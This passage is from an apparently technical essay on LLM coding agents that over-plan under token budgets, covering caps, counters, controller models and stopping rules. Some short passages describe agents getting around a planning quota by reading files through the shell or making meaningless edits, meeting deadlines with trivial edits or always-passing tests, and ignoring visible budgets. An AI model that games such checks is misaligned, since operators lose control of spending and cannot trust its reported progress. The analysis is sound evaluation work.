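The other repair allows an endless series of successors but restricts what each may take on trust. A successor's proof counts only if it concerns a claim an observer could check at each moment, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by a given time." "A later version will press the button by step 20" qualifies, but "some later version will press the button" doesn't, because no finite wait could show it to be false. Fallenstein and Soares combine this restriction with discounting, which gives later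 rewards less weight.

### What carries over to a finite budget

The puzzles have no ordinary solution because they never end. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* notes that such problems can arise even when an agent has only a few options at a time, as long as it faces infinitely many future choices. A run with a budget has a last turn. If the cap is 40 turns and implementation takes eight, the agent can stop planning after any number of turns from 0 to 32, and one of those 33 choices must be at least as good as the others. The agent can also reason backwards from the deadline. After 32 planning turns it has to start implementing, and after 31 it can compare starting immediately with planning for one more turn.

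An agent can have a best stopping point even without a deadline. The worked example had no cap, but the penalty for each step was enough to make three the right number. Waiting to drink the wine carries no such penalty, which is why there is no best day to open it.

It's still true for agents that a series of choices can go wrong even when each one looks right. An agent that compares its plan only with a slightly better plan is in the same position as the wine's owner, and it will keep planning until something outside the comparison stops it. If a budget cap stops it, the agent is left with an excellent plan and no implementation. Having a last turn doesn't prevent this if the agent ignores it.

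The paradox also matches an agent whose harness hides its remaining budget, because the agent can't reason backwards without knowing where the end is. Each turn looks much like the last, apart from a longer history, so an argument for one more round of planning on turn 10 works equally well on turn 30. The agent that wrote four cycles of plans for a single function call was in almost the same position. In each cycle it put off the call until the next, when it had no more reason to make it.

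An agent can be wrong to trust its later self even when its life is finite. Schwarz's *Rational procrastination* describes a professor who has to make an important phone call but keeps playing Farmville. He values present pleasure above future pleasure, so he judges it best to play now and call in the afternoon. In the afternoon, he reasons the same way and keeps playing. His plan fails because it depends on a later self who will see things differently. Nobody has shown that language models prefer the present in this way, but an agent that underestimates its own token use, as Bai and colleagues' models did, would also leave its later self too few tokens to finish the task.

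Warren Quinn's case of the self-torturer is a finite version of the puzzle about individually sensible steps. A man wears a device that runs an electric current through him. Each week he can turn it up one notch and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one notch and the next, so he always accepts, and he ends up rich and in agony. White (2017) argues that the man should judge each choice by the plan that would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, even if he never adopted one. For an agent, this would mean asking on each turn whether the turn fits within the amount of planning that made sense when the task arrived, rather than whether reading one more file would use little of the budget. White's approach suits a budgeted agent better than the infinite puzzles do, because a reasonable amount of planning exists and the harness can count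 the turns.

In *Plans And Decisions* (2005), Pollock argues that rational decision-making cannot aim to find the best plan, however "best" is defined. One difficulty is that a planner can nearly always improve a plan by extending it to some further goal. For example, a plan to fix a bug is better if it also adds a test, and better still if it also updates the documentation. Pollock proposes treating decision-making as an endless process with no precise target. For an agent on a budget, this is sensible only if it acts on its current plan while continuing to improve that plan. If the harness required a finished plan before the first edit, the agent would keep planning and never start implementing.

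### Tasks where planning pays

The formula implies that planning is worth more when a bad action is hard to undo, since the agent can't try something and then correct it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested how early choices affect later ones. They had a model answer questions by moving from item to item on a graph of linked facts until it reached the answer. Each question came with a section of the graph guaranteed to contain a route to the answer. They kept the model (Llama 3.1 8B by default) and the scores for each move fixed, and changed only how the agent chose its moves.

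One version, called greedy, took the move with the best immediate score. Another, called beam search, kept several partial routes open but still ranked them by immediate scores. The third, called lookahead, simulated a few moves ahead before choosing. As the routes got longer, the greedy version's accuracy fell sharply, and beam search helped only a little. Accuracy with lookahead fell more slowly.

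Much of the difference came from the first move. Wang and colleagues identified "myopic traps", moves that score well at first but lead to a poor part of the graph. Both versions that relied on immediate scores often fell into these traps on the first move. All three versions performed equally well when forced to make a correct first move, and all three failed when forced into the trap. In this setting, planning was most useful before the first move, and the versions without lookahead rarely recovered from an early mistake.

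They also prove that the greedy approach can do as badly as possible. For any scoring rule that prefers one action to another, someone who knows the rule can build a task in which the preferred action leads to nothing and the other leads to a reward of any size. Widening the search doesn't remove the problem, because the builder can always place the reward behind a first move that the beam drops. In some of these tasks, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best route. These are worst-case results for tasks designed to defeat the rule, so they don't show how often ordinary tasks are like this.

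The setting also favours lookahead. The agent knew exactly where each move would lead and had a score for the result while it was still planning. A coding agent has to guess what an edit will do or make the edit and run the tests. Version control lets it undo the edit, so trying it often takes less effort than working out its effects in advance. Lengthy planning makes more sense before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, publishing a package or sending an email. It can also make sense before the agent settles on a diagnosis, because reverting an edit doesn't correct a wrong belief like those in Shen and colleagues' failed runs.

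*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie et al., 2025) compares three plain models with five reasoning models on nine kinds of task. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four of them in an ordinary agent loop.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
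|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a valid plan | 20.0 | 60.0 | 90.9 | 93.6 |
| Predicting where a plan leads | 27.3 | 63.6 | 96.4 | 81.8 |
| Revising a plan after a surprise | 34.5 | 50.9 | 63.6 | 81.8 |
| Calling a tool with the right parameters | 89.2 | 82.9 | 86.5 | 16.2 |
| Household tasks in a text simulation | 89.1 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 83.6 |
| Shopping on a simulated website | 81.8 | 70.9 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
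| Answering questions by looking up facts | 29.1 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 43.6 |

The two reasoning models were far ahead on the three planning tasks. Only three of their six scores were above 90 per cent, although Zhou and colleagues describe the accuracies as consistently above that level. On the household and shopping tasks, where the agent had to finish a job, the reasoning models had no clear advantage. Most of these scores come from 55 tasks each, so the gap between the two Claude models on household tasks is three tasks.

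In the planning tasks, the grader scored the plan itself or a prediction about it. The results show that reasoning models write better plans, but they are weaker evidence that such plans help an agent finish other work. Some reasoning models also planned poorly. For example, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote valid plans for 19 per cent of the tasks and GLM-Zero for none.

DeepSeek-R1's low score on tool parameters is probably weak evidence about planning. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the model making up results when it had no real ones. But Gemini 2.0 Flash got exactly the same score, and neither score changed when the researchers gave the models extra attempts with feedback. Something about the test itself may have lowered both scores.

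Planning also seems to help more when the agent has new information. In a second set of runs, the models received feedback on an attempt, critiqued what had gone wrong, and tried again. GPT-4o's shopping score rose from 81.8 to 98.2 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for revising plans rose from 50.9 to 92.7 per cent. Some of the gain must come from the additional attempts. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got worse at choosing the right tool with this method, and its score fell from 61.8 to 18.2 per cent.

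These results can't show whether the reasoning was worth its cost, because Zhou and colleagues describe that cost inconsistently. In their abstract, they conclude that reasoning models cost more and take longer, but in their introduction they say that the plain models are generally slower and that most models use about the same number of tokens.

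## What a budget cap does to an agent that keeps planning

The worked example penalized the agent for each planning step but didn't limit the number of steps. Operators more often set a budget cap. Under a cap, extra steps appear to carry no penalty until one of them leaves too little of the budget for implementation, and then the chance of success drops to zero.

### The worked example with a cap

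Suppose the agent still plans in steps of 10,000 tokens, and its chance of solving the task after *n* steps is still *p*(*n*) = 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ. In this example, the agent also has a cap of 100,000 tokens, implementation takes 30,000, and the operator gains nothing from unspent tokens, as on a benchmark that grades only the result.

The agent then has room for seven planning steps, which use 70,000 tokens, leave exactly the 30,000 that implementation needs, and give a 0.886 chance of success. An eighth step would improve the plan and, without the cap, raise the chance to 0.892. With the cap, it leaves only 20,000 tokens for implementation, so the agent always fails.

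Planning completeness does not signal this drop, since it rises from 97.2 per cent after seven steps to 98.3 per cent after eight. An agent that keeps planning to raise completeness reaches the cap after ten steps, with a plan that is 99.4 per cent complete and no code.

The effect of the cap depends on how the agent decides to stop planning. An agent that weighs each step against a penalty of 0.05, as before, stops planning after three steps, uses 60,000 tokens in total and never reaches the cap. An agent that always plans for eight steps would usually succeed without a cap, though it would waste some tokens, and it always fails with this one. If an agent never stops planning, the cap only limits how many tokens it uses, because a larger budget wouldn't have produced any code either.

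### The implementation reserve

An agent rarely knows in advance how many tokens implementation will use. Suppose it uses either 30,000 or 60,000 with equal chance, and the agent finds out which only by doing it.

| Planning steps | Tokens left | Success if implementation costs 30,000 | Success if it costs 30,000 or 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70,000 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| 4 | 60,000 | 0.835 | 0.835 |
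| 5 | 50,000 | 0.861 | 0.431 |
| 6 | 40,000 | 0.877 | 0.438 |
| 7 | 30,000 | 0.886 | 0.443 |
| 8 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

Four planning steps are now best. A fifth leaves enough budget to finish only if implementation needs the smaller amount, which halves the chance of finishing, and the better plan can't make up for that. An agent that takes seven steps, the best number when the amount needed was certain, now succeeds only 44.3 per cent of the time.

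The tokens that the agent should keep back are its implementation reserve. The reserve is 30,000 tokens when the agent knows the cost and 60,000 when it doesn't. In general, let *B* be the cap, *k* the size of a planning step and *F*(*x*) the chance that implementation costs at most *x* tokens. The chance of success after *n* steps is then *p*(*n*) × *F*(*B* − *nk*), and one more step is worth taking only if

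*p*(*n* + 1) / *p*(*n*) > *F*(*B* − *nk*) / *F*(*B* − (*n* + 1)*k*).

The left side is the proportional improvement in the plan, and the right side is the proportional loss in the chance of finishing. After four steps, the plan would improve by a factor of 1.03 while the chance of finishing halved.

Reserving the average of 45,000 tokens for implementation is a mistake here, as it leaves room for five planning steps and gives a success rate of 0.431. The agent should reserve enough for the case where implementation uses the most tokens, unless that case is rare. Seven planning steps beat four only if the chance of that case is below about 6 per cent. Planning for one step too many also lowers the success rate by much more (0.405) than planning for one step too few (0.043).

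A twofold range is realistic, since Bai and colleagues found that token use can differ by up to 30 times between runs of the same task. The agent's own estimate is a poor basis for the reserve because models tend to underestimate how much more budget they will need, which *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found with five frontier models.

The reserve also has to grow with the plan if the cap counts text that the agent re-reads. Suppose implementation takes five turns, and the model re-reads everything it wrote while planning on each turn. If the cap counts each token only when it is new, seven planning steps fit. If it counts re-read tokens at a tenth of their number, four steps fit, with a total of 96,000 tokens including the re-reading during planning. If it counts them in full, only one step fits, and the chance of success is 0.600.

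### Doubling the cap as a test

When a run hits its cap with nothing built, the operator can double the cap and rerun it. The result helps distinguish an agent that plans a fixed amount from one that never stops planning.

In the example, an agent that always plans for eight steps needs 110,000 tokens, so it fails under the 100,000 cap. With 200,000 it finishes, and it succeeds 89 per cent of the time. An agent that never stops planning uses the larger budget to plan for 20 steps instead of ten and still builds nothing. An agent that spends 80 per cent of any budget on planning has 40,000 tokens left when the cap is doubled, which is enough to finish. One that spends 90 per cent has only 20,000 left and doesn't finish until the cap reaches 300,000.

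If a run succeeds only after its cap is doubled, the agent didn't necessarily over-plan, because the original cap may have been too low for the task. The operator has to compare that cap with the budget that successful runs on the task needed. A failure at the doubled cap is ambiguous too, since an agent that misdiagnosed the problem or kept retrying an impossible edit would also fail with a larger budget. Runs vary, so a success at the doubled cap may also be due to chance, and the operator should repeat the run at the original cap to check.

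The earlier test of Gemini 3.5 Flash on computer tasks also doubled the budget, from 20 steps to 40. The share of rounds that ran out of steps fell by about half, but the pass rate rose by only ten points, so most of the rounds that finished in time still failed. Beni's post on MissionControl doesn't report results from its doubled budgets.

An operator may be able to test a lower cap without any new runs. *SWE-smith* (2025) takes runs with a limit of 75 steps and assumes that a run that succeeded at step *n* would have failed under any limit below *n*. The solve rate at each lower limit is then the share of runs that succeeded within it. This works only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit, which is likely if it can't see the limit or ignores it. Most failed runs of the study's 32-billion-parameter model ended at the cost or turn limit, so their average cost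 mainly reflected the limit the researchers had set.

### Showing the agent its budget

An agent could avoid the drop in the table by watching its budget and starting implementation in time. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* tests whether agents do this. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that spending controls should be separate from the agent. The main worker in the test was GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent, on SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a budget of 50,000 tokens per task.

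Ramp first added a live count of tokens used and remaining to the prompt, and warned agents that they would fail the task if they exceeded the budget. In more than 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget. Ramp reports that success rates, average spending and turn counts hardly changed, though it gives no figures. It then told agents that their score would fall as they spent more, and again saw no change. Ramp also offered a tool for requesting more budget, which agents never called in over 5,000 turns.

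The unchanged spending is stronger evidence than the lack of any mention of the counter, because OpenAI hides its models' reasoning and an agent could react to a counter without writing about it.

Next, Ramp made the agent choose whether to continue or stop when it reached the limit. The agent chose to continue 97 per cent of the time when the instructions presented that as the default, and 79 per cent of the time when they presented both options neutrally. The change in wording therefore shifted the rate by 18 percentage points, although it had nothing to do with the state of the code. Continuing wasn't necessarily irrational, since the agent faced no penalty for using extra tokens, and stopping meant giving up on a task it had been told to finish.

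Ramp does not break down the agents' spending into planning and implementation, so we can't tell from this whether they over-planned. But it does show that an agent can reach a limit it can see without changing its behavior, which is all that over-planning requires.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test on a much simpler task. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, repaired 136 short Python functions, four times each under every condition. The cap of 1,532 tokens was enough for about two attempts. In one condition, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, saying the task was one item in a batch, to separate the effect of the budget information from the effect of adding any sentence.

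| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, budget not mentioned | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Cap, budget not mentioned | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The cap lowered the solve rate by 20 points and cut the tokens per solved task to about a twelfth. Telling the agent its budget worked no better than giving it an irrelevant sentence. Without that comparison, stating the budget would have appeared to produce a gain of 4.4 points. A countdown on every turn also did no better than a neutral message in the same place, at 58.0 per cent against 58.7 per cent.

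These agents had little opportunity to over-plan, because the harness asked for a complete program on every turn. The cap hurt them by reducing their attempts, so a fall in the solve rate under a cap isn't evidence of over-planning. A weaker model, Qwen3-4B, solved 11.1 per cent of a small set of tasks without a cap and none with one. Nabi and colleagues caution that larger models, or repository tasks that need exploration, might respond differently to a stated budget.

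### A separate controller

Because the worker didn't limit itself, Ramp had a second model, the controller, decide whether the worker could continue. When the worker reached its limit, the harness froze it and sent the controller a snapshot containing the task, the tokens used, the files changed, the tests run and the commands executed. The snapshot left out the worker's own assessment of its progress.

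Ramp scored the controller so that it would gain nothing by guessing. Approving more budget earned 1 point if the worker then solved the task and 0 if it failed, while denying always earned half a point. To maximise its average score, the controller should approve only when the worker is more likely to succeed than fail. Ramp tested six models on 100 tasks, half of which would succeed with more budget, so a controller that always gave the same answer would be right 50 per cent of the time.

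Only two controllers did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 67 per cent of tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 65 per cent. The other four scored between 49 and 56 per cent, about what coin-flipping would give on 100 tasks.

Ramp writes that four of the six controllers approved more budget "in almost every case", but this is inconsistent with its own accuracy figures. A controller that nearly always approved would be right on nearly all the tasks that deserved more budget and wrong on nearly all the others. GPT-5.4 was right on 58 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, so it approved 58 per cent of the tasks worth continuing and 60 per cent of the others, or 59 per cent overall. The same calculation gives overall approval rates of 53 to 56 per cent for the other five. If the table is right, the controllers were poor at predicting which runs would succeed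 and only slightly biased towards approval.

Two variations support that reading. When Ramp told the controllers the true chance of success for each task, all six made the right decision every time, so their errors didn't come from the arithmetic. When it added a brief recommendation from "a colleague", most of them followed it. Accuracy ranged from 64 to 100 per cent with good advice and from 6 to 52 per cent with bad advice. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the least, from 52 per cent with bad advice to 64 per cent with good.

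The controller's weakness for advice matters if the worker tends to over-plan, because a long, confident plan is also a kind of recommendation to continue. A controller that reads the plan would probably approve more budget than one that sees only files and tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 denied one request partly because the agent was "still in exploration mode", which is a more useful kind of reason. But a controller shouldn't cut off every agent that hasn't edited a file yet, because Cim and colleagues found long reading phases in successful runs too.

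Ramp's results are good evidence that an agent won't necessarily limit its own spending. They are weaker evidence for letting another model make the decision, because the best controller was still wrong roughly a third of the time.

### Stopping with most of the budget left

An agent that ignores its budget can also use too little of it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro difficult questions from BrowseComp, a test of persistent web research, with separate caps on searches and pages opened. In the ordinary agent loop, the averages were as follows.

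| Cap per tool | Searches made | Pages opened | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |

Raising the cap from 30 to 100 added only half a search per question. According to the researchers, the agent stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. The doubling test can't measure anything when an agent behaves this way, because few runs reach the cap.

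They then added a Budget Tracker, which told the agent after each tool result how many searches and page visits it had used and how many remained. It raised accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points. With the tracker and a cap of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8 per cent of BrowseComp questions correctly at 6.8 cents per question. This was about as accurate as the plain agent with a cap of 100, and a third cheaper.

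The gains are small. Besides showing the budget, the tracker began with guidance on how to use the tools at different budget levels, and each update included an instruction to make the best use of what was left. Without a neutral message for comparison, the results don't show how much of the gain came from seeing the budget. In a different setting, Nabi and colleagues' irrelevant sentence produced a gain of 7.2 points.

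A fuller version of the system planned with a checklist, checked its answers and used any remaining budget for new attempts. It answered 24.6 per cent of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 18.7 per cent when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, so using the leftover budget added about six points. These models are from 2025 and the task is search, which is mostly reading, so the result is weak evidence about when a coding agent should stop reading.

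The kind of budget may explain why this counter seemed to help and the token counters did not. An agent can count its searches, and each one reduces the budget by exactly one, but the agent can't easily predict how many tokens its next reply will take. Nabi and colleagues therefore suggest repeating their experiment with a limit on rounds.

Even a step counter doesn't always keep agents from running out of steps, though. *CodeClash* (2025), in which agents improve a program over several rounds of competition, allows 30 steps and $1 per round and shows the agent both totals after every step. Agents almost never reached the cost limit, but some models often used up all their steps.

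### What ten models did with five million tokens

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence on agents that reach a cap with nothing to deliver. Its benchmark, BOTTLED, gives an agent millions of items to label, such as product listings or documents that a person or a language model may have written. Asking the model about every item would far exceed the budget, so the agent has to build something that fits within it, such as a small trained model or a program, and apply it to the whole set.

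Each run had ten hours, one graphics processor and a budget of five million tokens. Each output token counted as two tokens and each cached token as a tenth of a token. The agent could check its remaining time and tokens at any time, and was instructed to do so regularly because the harness would stop the run when either ran out. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each attempted three tasks twice, for 60 runs.

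The harness stopped 21 runs at the token cap. In eight of them, the agent had not written the required output file. Four of the eight were GPT-5.6 Sol runs, and Qwen 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GLM 5.3 had one each. The other 13 runs already had a complete output file when they reached the cap. Writing a complete file early helps under a cap because a poor answer scores higher than a better one that the agent never finishes.

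In the one run of the eight that Sonthalia and colleagues describe, the agent's mistake was committing a large part of its budget to a single command without estimating the cost, rather than over-planning. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it had to watch its budget while it ran some calculations. It then started a script that labelled thousands of examples through one model call after another, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. Labelling examples is a step in building the cheaper model, so it counts as implementation by the definitions used here. The study doesn't break down the spending of the other seven runs, so we can't tell from it how many of them over-planned.

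The researchers then repeated all 21 runs with the budget still in the instructions, but they no longer stopped runs at the cap. Some scores, averaged by model and task, rose sharply.

| Model and task | Average with the cap | Average after the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting product attributes | 0.184 | 0.386 |
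| GPT-5.6 Sol, matching products to searches | 0.198 | 0.272 |

An agent that delivers nothing scores 0.500 on the detection task, so GPT-5.6 Sol went from a worthless result to a useful one once it could exceed its budget. An agent that never stopped planning would not have improved. The reruns started from scratch, so some of the change may be luck, and the researchers don't report how many of the eight runs that produced no file the first time produced one the second time.

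Lifting the cap did not fix most of the weak results. With the cap, 48 of the 60 runs scored below the range the same model got when it answered items one at a time, and 47 still did when the reruns were included. Many agents had stopped on their own with poor solutions. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite misread a truncated file listing, concluded that a set of 2.6 million items contained 49, labelled those and finished with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused.

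### Caps, counters, warnings and planning quotas

Developers offer several controls called budgets, which affect a planning agent differently. The table shows the effect of each on the worked example, with a cap of 100,000 tokens and an implementation that uses 30,000.

| Control | What the harness does | Agent that would plan for eight steps or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Ends or pauses the run at 100,000 tokens | Fails, with a plan and no code |
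| Visible counter | Shows the tokens left on each turn | Succeeds only if it acts on the number |
| Warning near the end | Sends a message at a set point | Succeeds only if it obeys, and the warning comes with at least 30,000 tokens left |
| Planning quota | Ends planning after 70,000 tokens | Implements in time, with a 0.886 chance of success |

A hard cap protects the operator's money. OpenAI's guide to limiting spending per run recommends counting the input before every call and reserving the most the call could cost. In its example, a call with 1,200 input tokens and up to 250 output tokens needs $0.0146 in reserve. This prevents the overspending that occurs when a harness checks its limit only between steps. But the money is reserved regardless of what the reply contains, so an agent can still use every reply to work on its plan.

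Some caps pause the run instead of ending it. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's hosted agents, describes a session spending cap that works this way and lets the operator raise, lower or remove the limit. For an agent that has only planned, a pause is better than termination because its files and analysis survive. Like Ramp's controller, the operator must then judge from a half-finished run whether more money would help.

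Whether a cap counts tokens or money also affects which kind of planning uses it up. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that output made up 2.7 per cent of the tokens but 51.1 per cent of the cost. A cap on raw tokens therefore mostly limits reading and re-reading, while a cap on money mostly limits how much the agent writes, including its reasoning.

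Anthropic's *Task budgets* is the most developed documentation on visible counters. The operator sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for the whole response to a request, and the model sees a running countdown. The countdown includes reasoning, tool calls, tool results and text once each, but not the history that the harness resends every turn. In Anthropic's example, three requests use 19,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget. In the worked example, this way of counting left room for seven planning steps.

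A task budget is advice to the model. Anthropic warns that the model may exceed it to finish an action that would be worse to interrupt, and recommends combining it with a separate hard limit on the length of each reply. Anthropic also says the model reasons less as the budget runs down, which would help an agent that over-plans, but gives no measurements. The feature works with Claude Opus 4.7 and most later Claude models, but not with Claude Opus 4.6. This may be because Anthropic trained newer models to follow the countdown, in which case Ramp's experience with a counter in the prompt may not apply to them.

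Anthropic suggests measuring how many tokens a sample of tasks uses without a budget, then starting with a budget at the 99th percentile. The worked example also showed that a budget should cover the expensive cases rather than the average one. This method won't correct over-planning by itself, though, because if the sampled runs over-plan, the budget will be large enough for later runs to do the same.

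Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, warns the model as its token budget runs down. In *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets*, the developer Vaughan (2026) explains that the operator sets thresholds, and the harness sends the model its remaining balance each time usage crosses one. If usage crosses several at once, the model gets a single message with the latest balance. When the budget reaches zero, the harness aborts the turn.

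The timing of the last warning matters most. In the worked example, a warning at 80 per cent of the cap leaves 20,000 tokens, too few to implement anything. If implementation might take 60,000 tokens, the warning has to arrive by the time the agent has used 40,000, well before most people would consider the run near its end. The operator should therefore set the warning by the number of tokens reserved for implementation, not by a round percentage.

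Codex also has a goal mode, in which the agent keeps working until it judges the goal complete or the budget runs out. Willison (2026), in *30th April 2026*, notes that the harness adds a prompt when the budget runs out, and Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, describes the prompt's purpose as wrapping up and summarising. The summary preserves a record of partial progress, but if the agent has used its whole budget on planning, it only adds another description of work that hasn't been done.

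A planning quota addresses the problem directly by limiting planning and leaving the rest of the budget alone. The nearest equivalent in model providers' documentation is a limit on hidden reasoning. AWS's *Extended thinking* describes a setting that limits how many tokens Claude 4 models can use for reasoning. The operator normally has to set this limit below the one on the whole reply, so some tokens remain for visible text and tool calls. For example, a 10,000-token reasoning limit inside a 16,000-token reply leaves at least 6,000 tokens for everything else. In a mode where the model reasons between tool calls, however, the reasoning limit can exceed the reply limit, so the setting no longer guarantees any tokens for text and tool calls.

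Even a strict reasoning limit covers only part of planning, because the agent can still read files for 30 turns or write its plan in a document. AutoCodeRover's limit on search rounds comes closer to a cap on all planning because it also covers reading.

The alternative is to leave planning unlimited and hold some budget outside the run. *SWE-Duel* (2026), in which coding agents set tasks for each other, gives each phase of the work its own 50 steps, so an agent can't use up one phase's budget in another. If required files are still missing at the end, the harness grants up to three recovery turns of six steps each. The agent can't use these steps early, so they act as a reserve for implementation. They would let an agent with a good plan carry it out, if 18 steps are enough and the agent doesn't use them to plan again.

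## Rules for ending the planning phase

A planning quota is the simplest stopping rule. The designer of any stopping rule picks a signal, such as a count of turns, the state of the files or the agent's own forecast, and decides whether the model itself, the harness or a separate controller applies the rule. The designer also decides what happens when the rule triggers. The agent may have to start implementing, hand the task to a person, ask for more budget or end the run.

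Any rule can end planning too early, when another planning step would have been worth the budget it used, or too late, when too little budget remains to implement the plan. Every signal a rule relies on is also a proxy for progress, so an agent may satisfy the rule without getting any closer to a result.

### What happens when a rule triggers

An accurate rule can still do harm if it triggers the wrong action. Jain and Vedam (2026) show this in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* for monitors that restart runs they predict will fail. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs would succeed if left alone, and that a monitor flags 45 of the 50 failing runs and five of the successful ones, making it 90 per cent accurate. If a restarted run succeeds with probability *r*, restarting the 50 flagged runs changes the number of successes by 50*r* − 5. That means five fewer successes if restarts never work and 35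 more if they work 80 per cent of the time. Jain and Vedam give the same range for a monitor this accurate.

The calculation also applies to a rule that makes agents start implementing, with *r* as the chance that an agent succeeds using the plan it already has. The rule helps if the agent has found the bug, because *r* is then high, but if the agent hasn't found it, ending planning on time gains nothing.

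Restarting is usually a poor response to over-planning, because the new attempt has to repeat the reading with a smaller budget. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used 147,002 recorded runs by three open models to simulate replacing unpromising runs with fresh attempts under the same total budget. Letting the original run continue solved more tasks and used fewer tokens in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and threshold they tried.

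Restarting a run can help at the right moment, but that moment is hard to find. Shen and colleagues restarted 30 runs at points they chose from their replays, after seven steps on average. The new attempts succeeded 39 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 26 per cent for continuing. An operator watching a live run doesn't have these replays, and restarting at a fixed tenth step instead lowered the success rate by seven points.

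Keeping earlier work seems to matter more. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) combines a small failure monitor with a retry that can use the earlier attempt's edits. With Qwen3.6-27B, the solve rate rose from 66.6 to 71.8 per cent when the retry had those edits, but only to 66.8 per cent when it started from scratch. An agent that has only planned has no edits to pass on, but it has notes and a history of what it read. A rule that ends planning should therefore let the same agent start implementing with that history intact.

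### A fixed planning quota

Once planning reaches the quota, the harness removes the reading tools or tells the agent to begin the work. This needs no judgement from any model.

The same quota can be too low for one agent and have no effect on another. A quota of 20 planning steps would not affect a typical successful GPT-6 Luna run on SWE-bench Verified, based on Cim and colleagues' timings, but it would interrupt at least half of Qwen3-Coder's successful runs before their first edit. Some of those runs might then have failed.

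A quota can also be too high. In the worked example without a cap, an agent that uses a full quota of seven steps nets 0.536 after the deductions for planning, while one that stops after three nets 0.642. The quota prevents analysis paralysis, but the agent still over-plans. An agent that treats the quota as an amount to use up might even plan for longer than it would have without one.

Jain and Vedam prove that for any fixed cutoff shorter than the whole budget, there are tasks on which cutting attempts off and restarting does worse than letting them run. If the budget has room for at least two attempts, there are also tasks on which the cutoff does better. Choosing a safe cutoff requires some knowledge of how long successful attempts take, and the same presumably holds for planning quotas. An operator should therefore base the quota on successful runs by the same model on similar tasks.

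An agent can get around a quota or a limit on hidden reasoning by planning in a form that the harness doesn't count. For example, if the harness counts calls to the file-reading tool, the agent can print files from the command line instead. Counting every token before the first change to a source file closes most of these gaps, but the agent can still end the count with a meaningless edit and go on planning.

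### A required early artefact

Some rules require the agent to produce something by a set point, such as a failing test that reproduces the bug, a rough version of the program, or a complete but crude output file. The agent then gets feedback from running it and has something to submit if it hits its cap. Most of the capped runs in Sonthalia and colleagues' labelling tasks had something to submit.

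The harness can also apply this rule when the agent tries to finish. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system that runs long scientific projects. When the agent declares that it is finished, the harness can send it a message as a new turn. The harness also marks a run as incomplete if the agent has committed no changes. This would catch an agent that writes its plan as an ordinary reply and stops.

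A deadline for the first edit can force agents to guess. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's comparison, agents that edited early tended to solve fewer tasks, and the researchers suggest a monitor that flags premature patches within the first ten steps. A deadline encourages the same early editing. Even without a deadline, first edits are often wrong on hard tasks. Among Cim and colleagues' SWE-bench Pro runs that eventually reached a correct fix, the first edit was correct in only 38 per cent, and the agent needed 3.6 versions on average. A wrong edit is easy to undo, but it may commit the agent to a wrong diagnosis.

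The rule is too lenient when an agent can meet the deadline with a trivial edit, such as a comment, an empty function or a test that always passes, and then go back to planning. The operator can instead require a script that reproduces the bug, which is harder to fake because the harness can check that it fails on the original code. A failing script doesn't prove that the agent understands the bug, but if it fails for the reason given in the bug report, it is at least evidence of progress.

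The operator also has to make sure that the harness detects edits correctly. In *Before the First Edit?*, Varun (2026) tested whether guidance meant to arrive before an agent's first source edit did so, comparing the contents of Python files before and after every action instead of relying on the name of the tool. In 76 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, the agent changed Python source in only 15, and the guidance came first in all 15. All of those changes used the structured editing tool, so the study doesn't show whether the guidance would also precede an edit made from the command line. The other 61 runs may include analysis paralysis, but a small model can fail to edit for many reasons.

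### Detecting turns without change

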